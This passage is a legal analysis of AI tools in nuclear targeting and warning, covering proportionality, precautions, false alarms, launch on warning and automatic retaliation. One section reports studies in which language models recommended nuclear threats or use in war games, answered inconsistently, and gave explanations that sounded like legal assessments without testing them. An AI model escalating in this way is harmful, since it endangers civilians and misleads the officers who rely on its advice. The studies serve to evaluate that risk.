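Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. It also contains the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Incidental harm means deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker does not aim to cause. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a strike that goes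 unexpectedly wrong is not disproportionate for that reason alone. The rule sets no ratio and no maximum number of deaths. In a Chatham House paper on proportionality, Gillard (2018) explains that officers must ask whether the attack would cause a given harm and whether they could expect that harm.

Article 57 requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and refrain from any attack they expect to be disproportionate. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break these rules. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

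An attack must therefore pass two separate tests on civilian harm. In a report on an expert meeting about proportionality, the ICRC explains that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. A proportionate strike is still unlawful if the planners could have achieved the same result with fewer civilian deaths and did not try.

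Customary law has close counterparts to these rules, and they matter here because states dispute how far the Protocol covers nuclear weapons. In *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) find that state practice has established a customary proportionality rule, worded nearly the same as the Protocol's. The ICRC also regards as customary the duties to assess an attack's proportionality beforehand and to cancel the attack if it is disproportionate.

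### Who owes precautions, and what "feasible" means

Most of the precautions fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Eric Talbot Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) recounts how the Protocol's drafters argued over that phrase. Switzerland complained that it might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and said it would apply the duties only to the high command. Austria, Sweden and others had similar worries. But according to the ICRC's commentary, a very large majority wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat in which a junior officer has to decide.

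At a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) in Sanremo, one speaker likewise held that the duties fall on anyone with the authority and practical ability to take precautions, regardless of rank. In a nuclear chain of command, that includes the staff who prepare strike options, the officers who choose which options to show the leader, and the leader. A software engineer who writes a general casualty model probably does not "plan" an attack, although one who adjusts it for a particular list of targets comes close to doing so.

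When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Other states have adopted much the same definition. Lack of time is one of those circumstances, but it does not limit every duty. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, explains that the duties to verify a target and to choose the least harmful means extend only to what is feasible, while the duty to refrain from a disproportionate attack has no such limit. A leader with four minutes may therefore skip a check that takes an hour, but may not order a strike while expecting it to cause excessive harm.

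Lawyers judge these decisions by the standard of a reasonable commander. The best-known version comes from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which in 2003 convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, a commander is answerable for facts he could easily have discovered, but not for those that emerged only after the attack.

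### An invented choice between two strikes

The target-options case shows how the tests work together. Suppose an AI tool offers two ways of destroying the same military airfield with the same warhead. Option A is an airburst, in which the fireball does not touch the ground. Option B is a ground burst, whose blast covers a smaller area but which draws up soil that becomes radioactive and falls downwind. The tool counts deaths from blast, heat and immediate radiation, but not from fallout. The figures are invented.

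| Option | Tool's estimate of civilian deaths | Deaths from fallout, omitted | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: airburst | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| B: ground burst | 4,000 | 9,000 | 13,000 |

The tool's estimates show 6,000 fewer deaths under B than under A, but when fallout is included, A causes 1,000 fewer deaths than B. If both options would put the airfield out of use equally well, the duty to minimise civilian harm favours A, and the tool has ranked them in the wrong order. This would be less clear if the target were a deep bunker that only a ground burst could destroy, because B would then offer a greater military advantage.

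The reversal is the less serious of the two errors. A difference of 1,000 deaths is about 8 per cent of either total, and a change in the wind could alter a real fallout estimate by far more. A planner with the corrected figures could reasonably defend either option, but an estimate for B that is less than a third of the true figure is much harder to defend.

That understatement matters most for proportionality. Suppose that no reasonable commander would accept more than 8,000 civilian deaths for this airfield. The law sets no such number, but every decision to strike implies that the expected deaths are acceptable. A is unlawful and B is lawful on the tool's estimates, but both are unlawful on the corrected estimates, so the leader should order neither.

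A ranking can hide this result even if its figures are right, because the best option on a list may still be illegal. The list may also omit better options. Taking all feasible precautions could mean using a smaller warhead or a conventional missile, or waiting for the wind to change, and a leader who sees only A and B may not think of these.

### What the planners and the leader should have known

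The planners have probably breached the duty to take precautions. Every nuclear planner knows that ground bursts produce heavy local fallout, so they could expect those deaths in Gillard's sense. They could also easily have found the omission by running the tool on the same warhead at two burst heights, which would have shown that its output never included deaths downwind.

The officers cannot excuse themselves by saying that they prepared the option years earlier, in peacetime, when most of humanitarian law did not apply. An officer who takes a stored option from the library during a war and sends it up the chain is planning an attack at that point, and has to check its figures then. The outside supplier that built the tool kept its workings secret, but this is a weak excuse because the officers could still have compared the tool's results with those of an older fallout model. If they could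 not check the estimate, they should have told the leader so or left it out.

Whether the leader breached the duty depends on the briefing. If officers presented 4,000 as the total expected deaths and assured the leader that they had tested the tool, the leader probably made reasonable use of the available information, because leaders have to rely on their staff and nobody can rebuild a casualty model in a few minutes. If the screen showed the label "blast and heat only", a leader who ignored it and ordered B breached the duty.

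The hardest case is a briefing that does not mention fallout. The better view is that the leader should still have asked whether the figure includes it, because asking takes seconds and someone who alone can order a nuclear strike has good reason to learn the weapons' basic effects beforehand. The leader could argue that checking the model was the staff's job. No court has applied the reasonable-commander standard to a nuclear decision, so the point remains open.

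The reason the leader had only minutes also matters, because the country is already at war and may be choosing when to strike. If a staff timetable set the deadline, rather than the enemy, waiting for a better estimate was feasible. Checking before launch is especially important because the duty to cancel an attack soon becomes impossible to carry out. If an officer noticed after a bomber had taken off that the estimate left out fallout, the crew would have to be told to hold back, but nobody can recall a land-based missile.

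The state is responsible for the conduct of both the planners and the leader. If the planners failed to take feasible precautions, the state breached its duty even if the leader acted reasonably. Criminal liability has separate requirements.

### Whether people catch such errors

Whether relying on a tool is reasonable depends partly on how well its users notice its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for this bias and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from nine countries.

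Each participant judged from pictures whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and made some of the advice wrong. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9 per cent of trials.

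The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better-calibrated trust, possibly because of their training. But the difference may also reflect skill at the task. The cadets got 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who are usually right have less reason to change their minds. The surveys were also three years apart, and results for cadets may not hold for senior commanders.

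The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues had varied the testing label and the accuracy of the advice separately, so the label did not show whether a given answer was right, yet they take the difference as a sign of good calibration. This is worrying for nuclear planning, because planners who hear that a casualty model has passed extensive tests may likewise trust it more, even if none of those tests covered fallout.

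Other research is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs, which is somewhat reassuring about professional planners. But most of the studies that found the bias asked people to make predictions, which are harder than identifying something in front of them, and estimating civilian deaths also requires prediction.

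A tool's good record can make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. A casualty model that was always right about blast effects could therefore make its users less likely to notice its errors about fallout. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that commanders may defer to faulty planning advice, but theirs is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

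Rejecting a machine's output can be just as deadly as accepting it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Requiring officers to distrust software would therefore not ensure that they protected civilians.

None of these experiments involved nuclear weapons. In the West Point task, a cadet could look at the aircraft again, but the leader in the target-options case has nothing comparable to check the figure 4,000 against, so the chance of catching the error depends on whether someone on the staff has a second source.

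### How language models behave in nuclear scenarios

Casualty estimates would more likely come from a physics simulation than a language model. But staff may use language models to summarise the results or compare courses of action, and researchers have begun to test how such models choose between nuclear and other options.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test. It used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. It varied the country the model advised and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences saying that that country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, a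 threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force.

The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. The highest rate was 1.9 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. They recommended nuclear threats far more often. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. The combined rate averaged 31 per cent when the models were advising North Korea and 10 per cent when they were advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

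The instability of the answers is more relevant to precautions. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the choices had changed. A planner who asked once would not know whether the answer was typical. Asking again takes seconds, so it seems to be a feasible precaution. But consistency proves little by itself, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

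*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that a model's choices can also vary with the language of the prompt. Nine models played the only nuclear power in a contest between two invented countries. All saw the same nine rounds of history, with only the language varied, and then chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues, who cite the study, report that some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English, although the language of the prompt has no bearing on whether a strike is lawful.

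Models are more likely to use nuclear weapons in longer simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model made a concession. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but did so in every game that had one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

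In one simulated game, GPT-5.2 ordered an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". One of the simulation's random accidents turned the order into all-out nuclear war. The model's explanation used the language of distinction, but the game did not test whether the targets were military or how many civilians would die. A staff officer could mistake such an explanation for a legal assessment.

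The benchmark used single multiple-choice questions in English and had no human answers for comparison, while Payne's models acted as leaders, not advisers. A military system with its own instructions and data might behave differently. None of the studies asked a model to estimate civilian harm or apply Article 57, so they do not show that models would break these rules. The results still show that a planner should not treat a single recommendation as a stable judgement.

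### Whether a human must make the judgement

Lawyers disagree about whether the targeting rules require a person to weigh the facts or only require a lawful result. Suppose the tool in the target-options case instead includes fallout in its estimate, makes no mistakes and recommends a lawful strike. The leader approves the strike without reading the estimate. The leader has complied if only the result matters, but not if the rules require human judgement, even though a careful leader would have ordered the same strike.

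The ICRC takes the second view. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it says that distinction, proportionality and precautions require context-specific judgements by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. It adds that AI systems, including those that only support decisions, must leave those people able to make these judgements. Greece and Germany have also said that the law requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets.

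Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not say who or what must perform it. A machine might one day do it as well as a person or better, and civilians would then be safer if it did. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued similarly in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself". Britain has called for a human-centred approach but said that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable.

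The text partly supports the ICRC's position. Only people can be "those who plan or decide", because only people can owe a duty or refrain from a decision. But people can bear the duty without doing all the thinking themselves, and commanders already delegate much of it. Jensen gives the example of a fighter pilot who attacks a target that a team including a lawyer has already reviewed. The pilot releases the bomb without repeating the analysis, and few lawyers would call that unlawful.

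The ICRC's case is stronger on proportionality than on verification. Whether a building is a barracks is a question of fact, and a sensor may help establish it more reliably than a person could alone. Deciding whether civilian harm is "excessive" requires a value judgement, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, points out that a system would have to learn this judgement from precisely labelled examples, which are almost impossible to produce because the standard is deliberately vague. Jensen regards this as a technical and conceptual obstacle, not a legal one, but for now it is a good reason to doubt that a machine could satisfy even his test.

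Some software could make human judgement meaningless without formally removing it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents based on language models, which can plan their own steps and use other tools. Such an agent might decide which sensors to consult and how to reconcile a drone image of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a small convoy. By the time an officer sees the combined picture of the battlefield, the agent has made many of the judgements that the officer's decision depends on. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

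Davidovic concludes that such agents are incompatible with human judgement and control in lethal operations. Human analysts also filter what commanders see, but a commander can ask an analyst why she discounted a report and hold her to the answer, whereas a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its result. Davidovic's argument is about conventional warfare, however, and relies mainly on international policy frameworks, not on the wording of Article 57. She also accepts that it is unclear how far such systems have come in practice.

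The existing rules are therefore ambiguous about whether the leader must personally weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. They do require people to answer for the decision and to have good grounds for relying on whatever analysis they used. The two sides would largely agree on the target-options case as it stands, because a tool that omits 9,000 deaths fails both the test of lawful results and the test of human judgement.

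### Whether large strikes fail whoever chooses them

Opponents of nuclear weapons may reply that this analysis is irrelevant because a large warhead over a city would kill too many civilians for any military advantage to justify, whether a general or a computer picked the target. Article 51 also supports their position. It treats as indiscriminate any bombardment that handles several clearly separate military objectives in a city as one, and a warhead that destroys a barracks, a depot and everything between them seems to fit that description.

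The objection is right for such strikes, and a government cannot blame an AI tool for a result that anyone would have expected. The objection is weaker for an attack with a small warhead on an isolated base, where the law remains unsettled. If some such attacks are lawful, an error in estimating fallout can make an unlawful one look lawful.

AI can also change which strikes a government is willing to consider. A leader who would refuse to strike a target near a city based on a general's guess at the death toll might approve the strike if an AI system estimates 4,000 deaths and ranks it as the least harmful option. The estimate may be wrong, and even if it is right, that many deaths may still be excessive. A good tool could instead discourage a nuclear strike by showing that the fallout would reach a neighbouring country or that a conventional missile would be enough.

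The risk of false assurance grows with the size of the plan. Britain has declared that military advantage refers to the attack as a whole, not only to its separate parts. Planners who count the advantage this way must also count the harm across the whole attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a plan uses 30 warheads and the tool lists 4,000 expected deaths beside each. A leader who approves the strikes one at a time never sees the total of 120,000, or any deaths that arise only from the combined fallout.

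## Launching on a machine's warning and retaliating automatically

In the false-warning case, the leader believes a war is under way only because an AI system has wrongly reported one, whereas the leader in the target-options case knows there is a war. Several times during the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems running on far simpler computers reported attacks that were not happening. Each time, people discovered the error before anyone launched.

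### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a large Soviet attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Missile crews went on their highest alert, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. Radars had detected none either, and relations with the Soviet Union were calm enough that officers had doubts from the start.

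A faulty circuit caused the next alarm. Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A few minutes later, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles from submarines.

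Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the false alerts, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Officers disbelieved the resulting attack warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

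On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that several American Minuteman missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel at the warning centre near Moscow, correctly judged that the alarm was false (UPI, 2019). He apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

Senators Hart and Goldwater thought the 1980 alarms showed that the system as a whole worked, because people had evaluated the bad data correctly. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the incident minute by minute and is less reassuring. Officers could see from the direct sensor feeds that there was no attack, and NORAD had indicated this three times. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a higher-level conference, which the senators describe as a way of ending the incident, and the Pacific airborne command post took off.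 The alert lasted 33 minutes. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees nothing, since people follow checklists and give weight to whatever the screen shows. The senators are right that nobody came close to launching, but the error was easy to catch.

### How much an alarm proves

Even with a very good sensor, most alarms can be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. In a billion hours, it would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 990 divided by 10,990, or about 9 per cent.

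Requiring a second sensor with the same rates to agree greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. Both sensors would detect 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but they would raise a false alarm in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. If the second sensor errs in half the cases where the first does, most of this benefit disappears.

| What reports an attack | True reports in a billion hours | False reports | Chance that a report is true |
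|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 980 | 0.1 | Above 99.9% |
| Two sensors, the second repeating half of the first's errors | 980 | 5,000 | 16% |

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If a crisis raises that likelihood to one in 10,000 per hour, a single sensor's alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. Leaders therefore have good reason to take warnings more seriously in a crisis. But if the software's confidence score already accounts for political tension, a leader who adjusts for it again counts the same evidence twice.

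In American records, Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. None of these threats turned out to be an attack. Only four events in that period led to the next level of conference: the training tape, the faulty circuit, a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit, and a Soviet training launch with an unusual trajectory.

### Losing the independence of the sensors

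Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars detect a solid object, so a natural event that causes a false alarm in one will usually not cause one in the other. The calculation for two independent sensors depends on their readings staying separate until they reach the officers' screens.

A model that merges satellite and radar data can undermine the check that two separate sensors provide. If engineers train the model on simulated attacks, it may learn to treat a faint radar return as a missile whenever the satellite data show a bright flash. A flash of sunlight could then cause it to mistake a faint radar return for a missile. The officers would see a single high-confidence report and might believe that two sensors had independently detected an attack. Using two models would not necessarily help if both were trained on the same simulations.

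Merging could also remove the signs that exposed the error in 1980. The faulty circuit lay between NORAD and the other command posts, so officers could compare its output with sensor data that reached them directly. The numbers also looked random, whereas a learned model is more likely to produce a coherent picture of an attack. Podvig imagines an AI-generated assessment in place of the numerical display, and points out that calling NORAD might not resolve officers' doubts if NORAD did not know how the software had produced the assessment.

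After the 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A state could apply this fairly inexpensive remedy to AI by letting a model merge the data while still showing officers each sensor's own reading.

### The law on an honest mistake in war

IHL governs a launch on a false warning, but its duty to do everything feasible to verify applies to the target rather than the warning. Officers might confirm that every target on their list is a missile base or command bunker and still be wrong about whether the enemy has attacked.

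The warning matters more under the proportionality rule. A leader who believes that hundreds of missiles are in flight expects a large military advantage from destroying the enemy's remaining forces. If the warning is false, it is hard to identify any advantage that would justify the civilian deaths. A reasonable commander would want officers to check the warning if they have time, and comparing a merged report with the direct sensor data might take only seconds.

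Legal discussions of honest mistakes usually begin with Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue his retreating army. The pursuit never came, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, finding that the situation as he saw it allowed him to conclude honestly that military necessity required the destruction. Under what lawyers now call the Rendulic rule, a court judges a commander by the facts as they appeared at the time.

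An honest mistake is probably not enough to excuse an attack on civilians. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) discusses the lawyer Marko Milanovic's view that IHL appears to excuse such an attack if the mistake was also reasonable, but that an unreasonable mistake breaches the duty to take precautions. His example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The crew had an outdated map and thought they were attacking a Yugoslav military supply office. Milanovic thinks there were plenty of feasible ways to discover the error.

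The leader in the false-warning case honestly believes the warning. That belief is reasonable if the staff checked the direct sensor data, found that it agreed with the model, and had good test results for the model on attacks of this kind. It is much harder to defend if a radar station detected no attack and nobody checked with it. The state's position can also be worse than the leader's. If engineers removed the direct feeds, or the ministry never tested the model on decoys, the leader may have had no way of discovering the mistake, but the state created that ignorance. The same applies if officers could not inspect an outside supplier's model, because the government chose to depend on it. Hathaway and Khan similarly argue that many "mistakes" in conventional air strikes are the predictable result of a faulty system, which states have a legal obligation to correct.

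### Mistaken self-defence under the UN Charter

The leader also needs a legal ground for using force at all. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". If the warning is false, no attack has occurred.

On a strict reading, a launch on a false warning is unlawful however carefully officers checked the warning. The International Court of Justice gave this reading some support in 2003, when it held in a dispute over American attacks on Iranian oil platforms that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective". CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* cites that judgment and notes that mistakes and involuntary acts may amount to an unlawful use of force. However, the case did not involve a false warning, so the ruling does not decide whether such a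 launch is unlawful.

*The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), a student law review article on the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down near Tehran in 2020, considers two rules that are more lenient. One would excuse any honest mistake, and the other would excuse an honest mistake only if it was also reasonable. State practice gives the second some support. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. Milanovic tentatively accepts an excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes, but only in on-the-spot reactions with no time to deliberate.

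A nuclear launch fits that exception badly. A warship's crew that waits too long may have no second chance to defend itself, but a state with missile submarines at sea can usually still retaliate after the first detonation, so the short deadline for deciding whether to launch comes partly from the state's own plans.

Calling a mistaken launch lawful self-defence also creates a logical problem. The country it hits has done nothing wrong and is suffering a real nuclear attack. If the launch were lawful, that country would arguably have no right to defend itself, since a state may not use force against lawful self-defence. It makes more sense to treat the launch as unlawful and the mistake, if it counts at all, as a reason to reduce the launching state's responsibility afterwards. States have never agreed on this, and the law remains ambiguous.

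### Whether any rule limits launch on warning

No treaty forbids a state from adopting launch on warning, and the nuclear-armed states have not accepted a customary ban. The NPT review conferences have urged lower alert levels, but only as political commitments. No rule requires a minimum number of sensors, a confidence threshold or a waiting period before a leader may order a launch.

If the missiles are really on their way, the law of self-defence does not require a leader to wait for them to land. Many lawyers hold that the attack has already begun. Others would rely on anticipatory self-defence. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* describes this as the only basis, on the prevailing view, for striking before the enemy does. Either way, the response must be necessary and proportionate.

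Critics' best argument against launch on warning is that it fails the test of necessity, because a state whose submarines guarantee that it can retaliate an hour later has no need to act on a sensor report that might be false. Military planners would answer that the first missiles to land could destroy the sensors and command posts a government needs to direct any response, as Hart and Goldwater pointed out. That is a real military reason to act quickly. No court has ruled on the critics' argument, which is stronger for a state whose submarines can receive orders after an attack than for one that relies on land-based missiles.

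Russia came close to this kind of decision in 1995, when its warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket. Boris Yeltsin and his advisers followed it on the terminals of their nuclear briefcases. The crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. AI that processed the data faster could have given them more of that time to think. Governments could instead use the time saved to shorten the timetable. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, warned of such compression. The law does not specify which of these uses a government should choose.

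### What is known about Perimeter

A government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to launch on warning. Two former Soviet insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter, the system often called the Dead Hand, was meant to provide that assurance so that an overeager leader would not launch too early in a crisis. Their account comes from a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

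Outsiders know Perimeter mainly from accounts like IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which describes it as a series of checks. Someone first had to switch the system on. It then checked for signs that a nuclear weapon had struck Soviet soil and, if it found them, tested the communication links to the General Staff. If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared for a time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down on the assumption that officials who could order a counterattack were still alive. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

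On this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and left the launch decision to a person. The Moscow Times (2020), however, cites reports of a system that would trigger missile launches automatically, and RAND calls it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. RAND's description is compatible with a crew in a bunker making the decision, because duty officers are not national leaders. The insiders' account is more detailed, so the better-supported view is that a person made the final launch decision, but nobody outside Russia can confirm how Perimeter works today. In 2020 Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, but that is not specific evidence about Perimeter. None of these accounts describes Perimeter as using machine learning.

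An automatic-retaliation system launches without a crew in the bunker. It has one legal advantage over launch on warning because it launches only after detecting nuclear detonations, so if its sensors are right, an armed attack has certainly occurred. But the sensors may be wrong, and RAND counts a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand among three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

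### Automatic retaliation as a reprisal

A retaliatory strike needs no special legal justification if it hits military objectives and satisfies the rules on proportionality and precautions. A strike on a city in return for the destruction of another does not satisfy them, so a government would have to defend it as a belligerent reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. Rymarczyk (2025) notes that the customary rules compiled by the ICRC still recognise reprisals under stringent conditions.

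A reprisal must respond to a serious violation of IHL that the enemy has already committed. Sensors can detect a detonation's flash, shock wave and radiation, but these do not show who was responsible. The explosion might be an accident with the state's own warhead or an attack by a third country. A detonation is also not always a clear violation, since the law on a small strike against an isolated military target is unsettled. Programmers could limit the system to cases where the violation is obvious, such as the destruction of several cities within minutes, but the system would still have to identify the attacker.

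Reprisals are also a last resort. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a state may use them only after a warning has failed to stop the enemy's crimes. With automatic retaliation, nobody is left to give that warning or judge the enemy's response. Announcing in peacetime that the system exists would be a poor substitute, because the tribunal had in mind an enemy that is already committing crimes and refuses to stop. It is also doubtful that automatic retaliation would serve the purpose of a reprisal, which is to make the enemy obey the law. The threat may deter an attack, but carrying it out once the exchange is over and the government is dead looks more like revenge.

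Proportionality here means comparing the response with the enemy's violation, whereas the targeting rules use military advantage for the comparison. A machine could do part of this by counting detonations, estimating deaths from population maps and choosing a response of similar size, though the attack might have destroyed many of the sensors it needed. A system whose only plan was to launch everything would respond disproportionately to a single small detonation.

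The decision must come from the highest political or military level, and the tribunal expressly said that local commanders may not take it. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* likewise lists authorisation at government level as a condition. A machine's decision would not meet this requirement. Nor would a decision by the duty officers in Perimeter's bunker, unless their government had validly made it for them beforehand.

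Finally, the state must end its reprisals once the enemy complies with the law. Perimeter's waiting period, as the insiders describe it, slightly resembles this condition, because the system shut down if the attacks stopped and the links to the General Staff still worked. But if those links were dead, an enemy offering a ceasefire would have no one to contact. An automatic system could pause between salvos to check for new detonations, but it would also need some way to recognise an offer to stop.

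### The ban on reprisals against civilians

Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians. Rymarczyk notes that it also bans reprisals against cultural objects, the environment, infrastructure that people need to survive and installations containing dangerous forces. If a state accepts that these rules cover nuclear weapons, it cannot lawfully launch an automatic strike on a city as a reprisal, even if the system meets every condition that customary law sets for reprisals. This restriction applies to Russia, China and North Korea unless they can show that the Protocol as a whole does not cover nuclear weapons.

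When it ratified the Protocol in 1998, Britain reserved the right to respond to an enemy's serious and deliberate attacks on British civilians or civilian objects with measures that the Protocol would otherwise prohibit. The sole purpose must be to make the enemy stop. Britain may act only after the enemy has disregarded a formal warning and the highest level of government has made the decision. The measures must not be disproportionate or breach the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and they must end when the violations do. A British system that retaliated without a fresh warning and a fresh decision would therefore fall outside the reservation. Britain could argue that its nuclear declaration lifts the Protocol's ban for nuclear weapons, but the conditions in customary law would still apply.

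For the four nuclear-armed states outside the Protocol, customary law decides whether reprisals against civilians are lawful. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reports that the Yugoslav tribunal called such reprisals an inherently barbarous way of seeking compliance. The tribunal held that all parties to a conflict must refrain from them. The ICRC's study of customary law was more cautious. It found it difficult to say that a ban had fully formed, because of contrary practice, and equally difficult to say that a right to such reprisals survived. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to rule on reprisals, saying only that proportionality would govern any right to them.

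### Whether switching the system on was the decision

A defender of automatic retaliation can reply that a human did decide. The government chose the conditions for a launch, knew what would follow and had officers switch the system on. People often make decisions whose effects depend on later events they do not control. A soldier who lays a mine has decided to use it, even though someone else's footstep sets it off. On this view, the machine only carries out an order that the highest authority has already given.

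The reply is right that the people who authorised the system used the weapons through it, and they cannot disown the launch on the ground that no one was present at the end. The reply could also satisfy the condition about the level of the decision, but only if the government itself ordered the activation. If the officers who switch the system on during the crisis in the test case do so on their own authority, the reply fails even if its premises are accepted.

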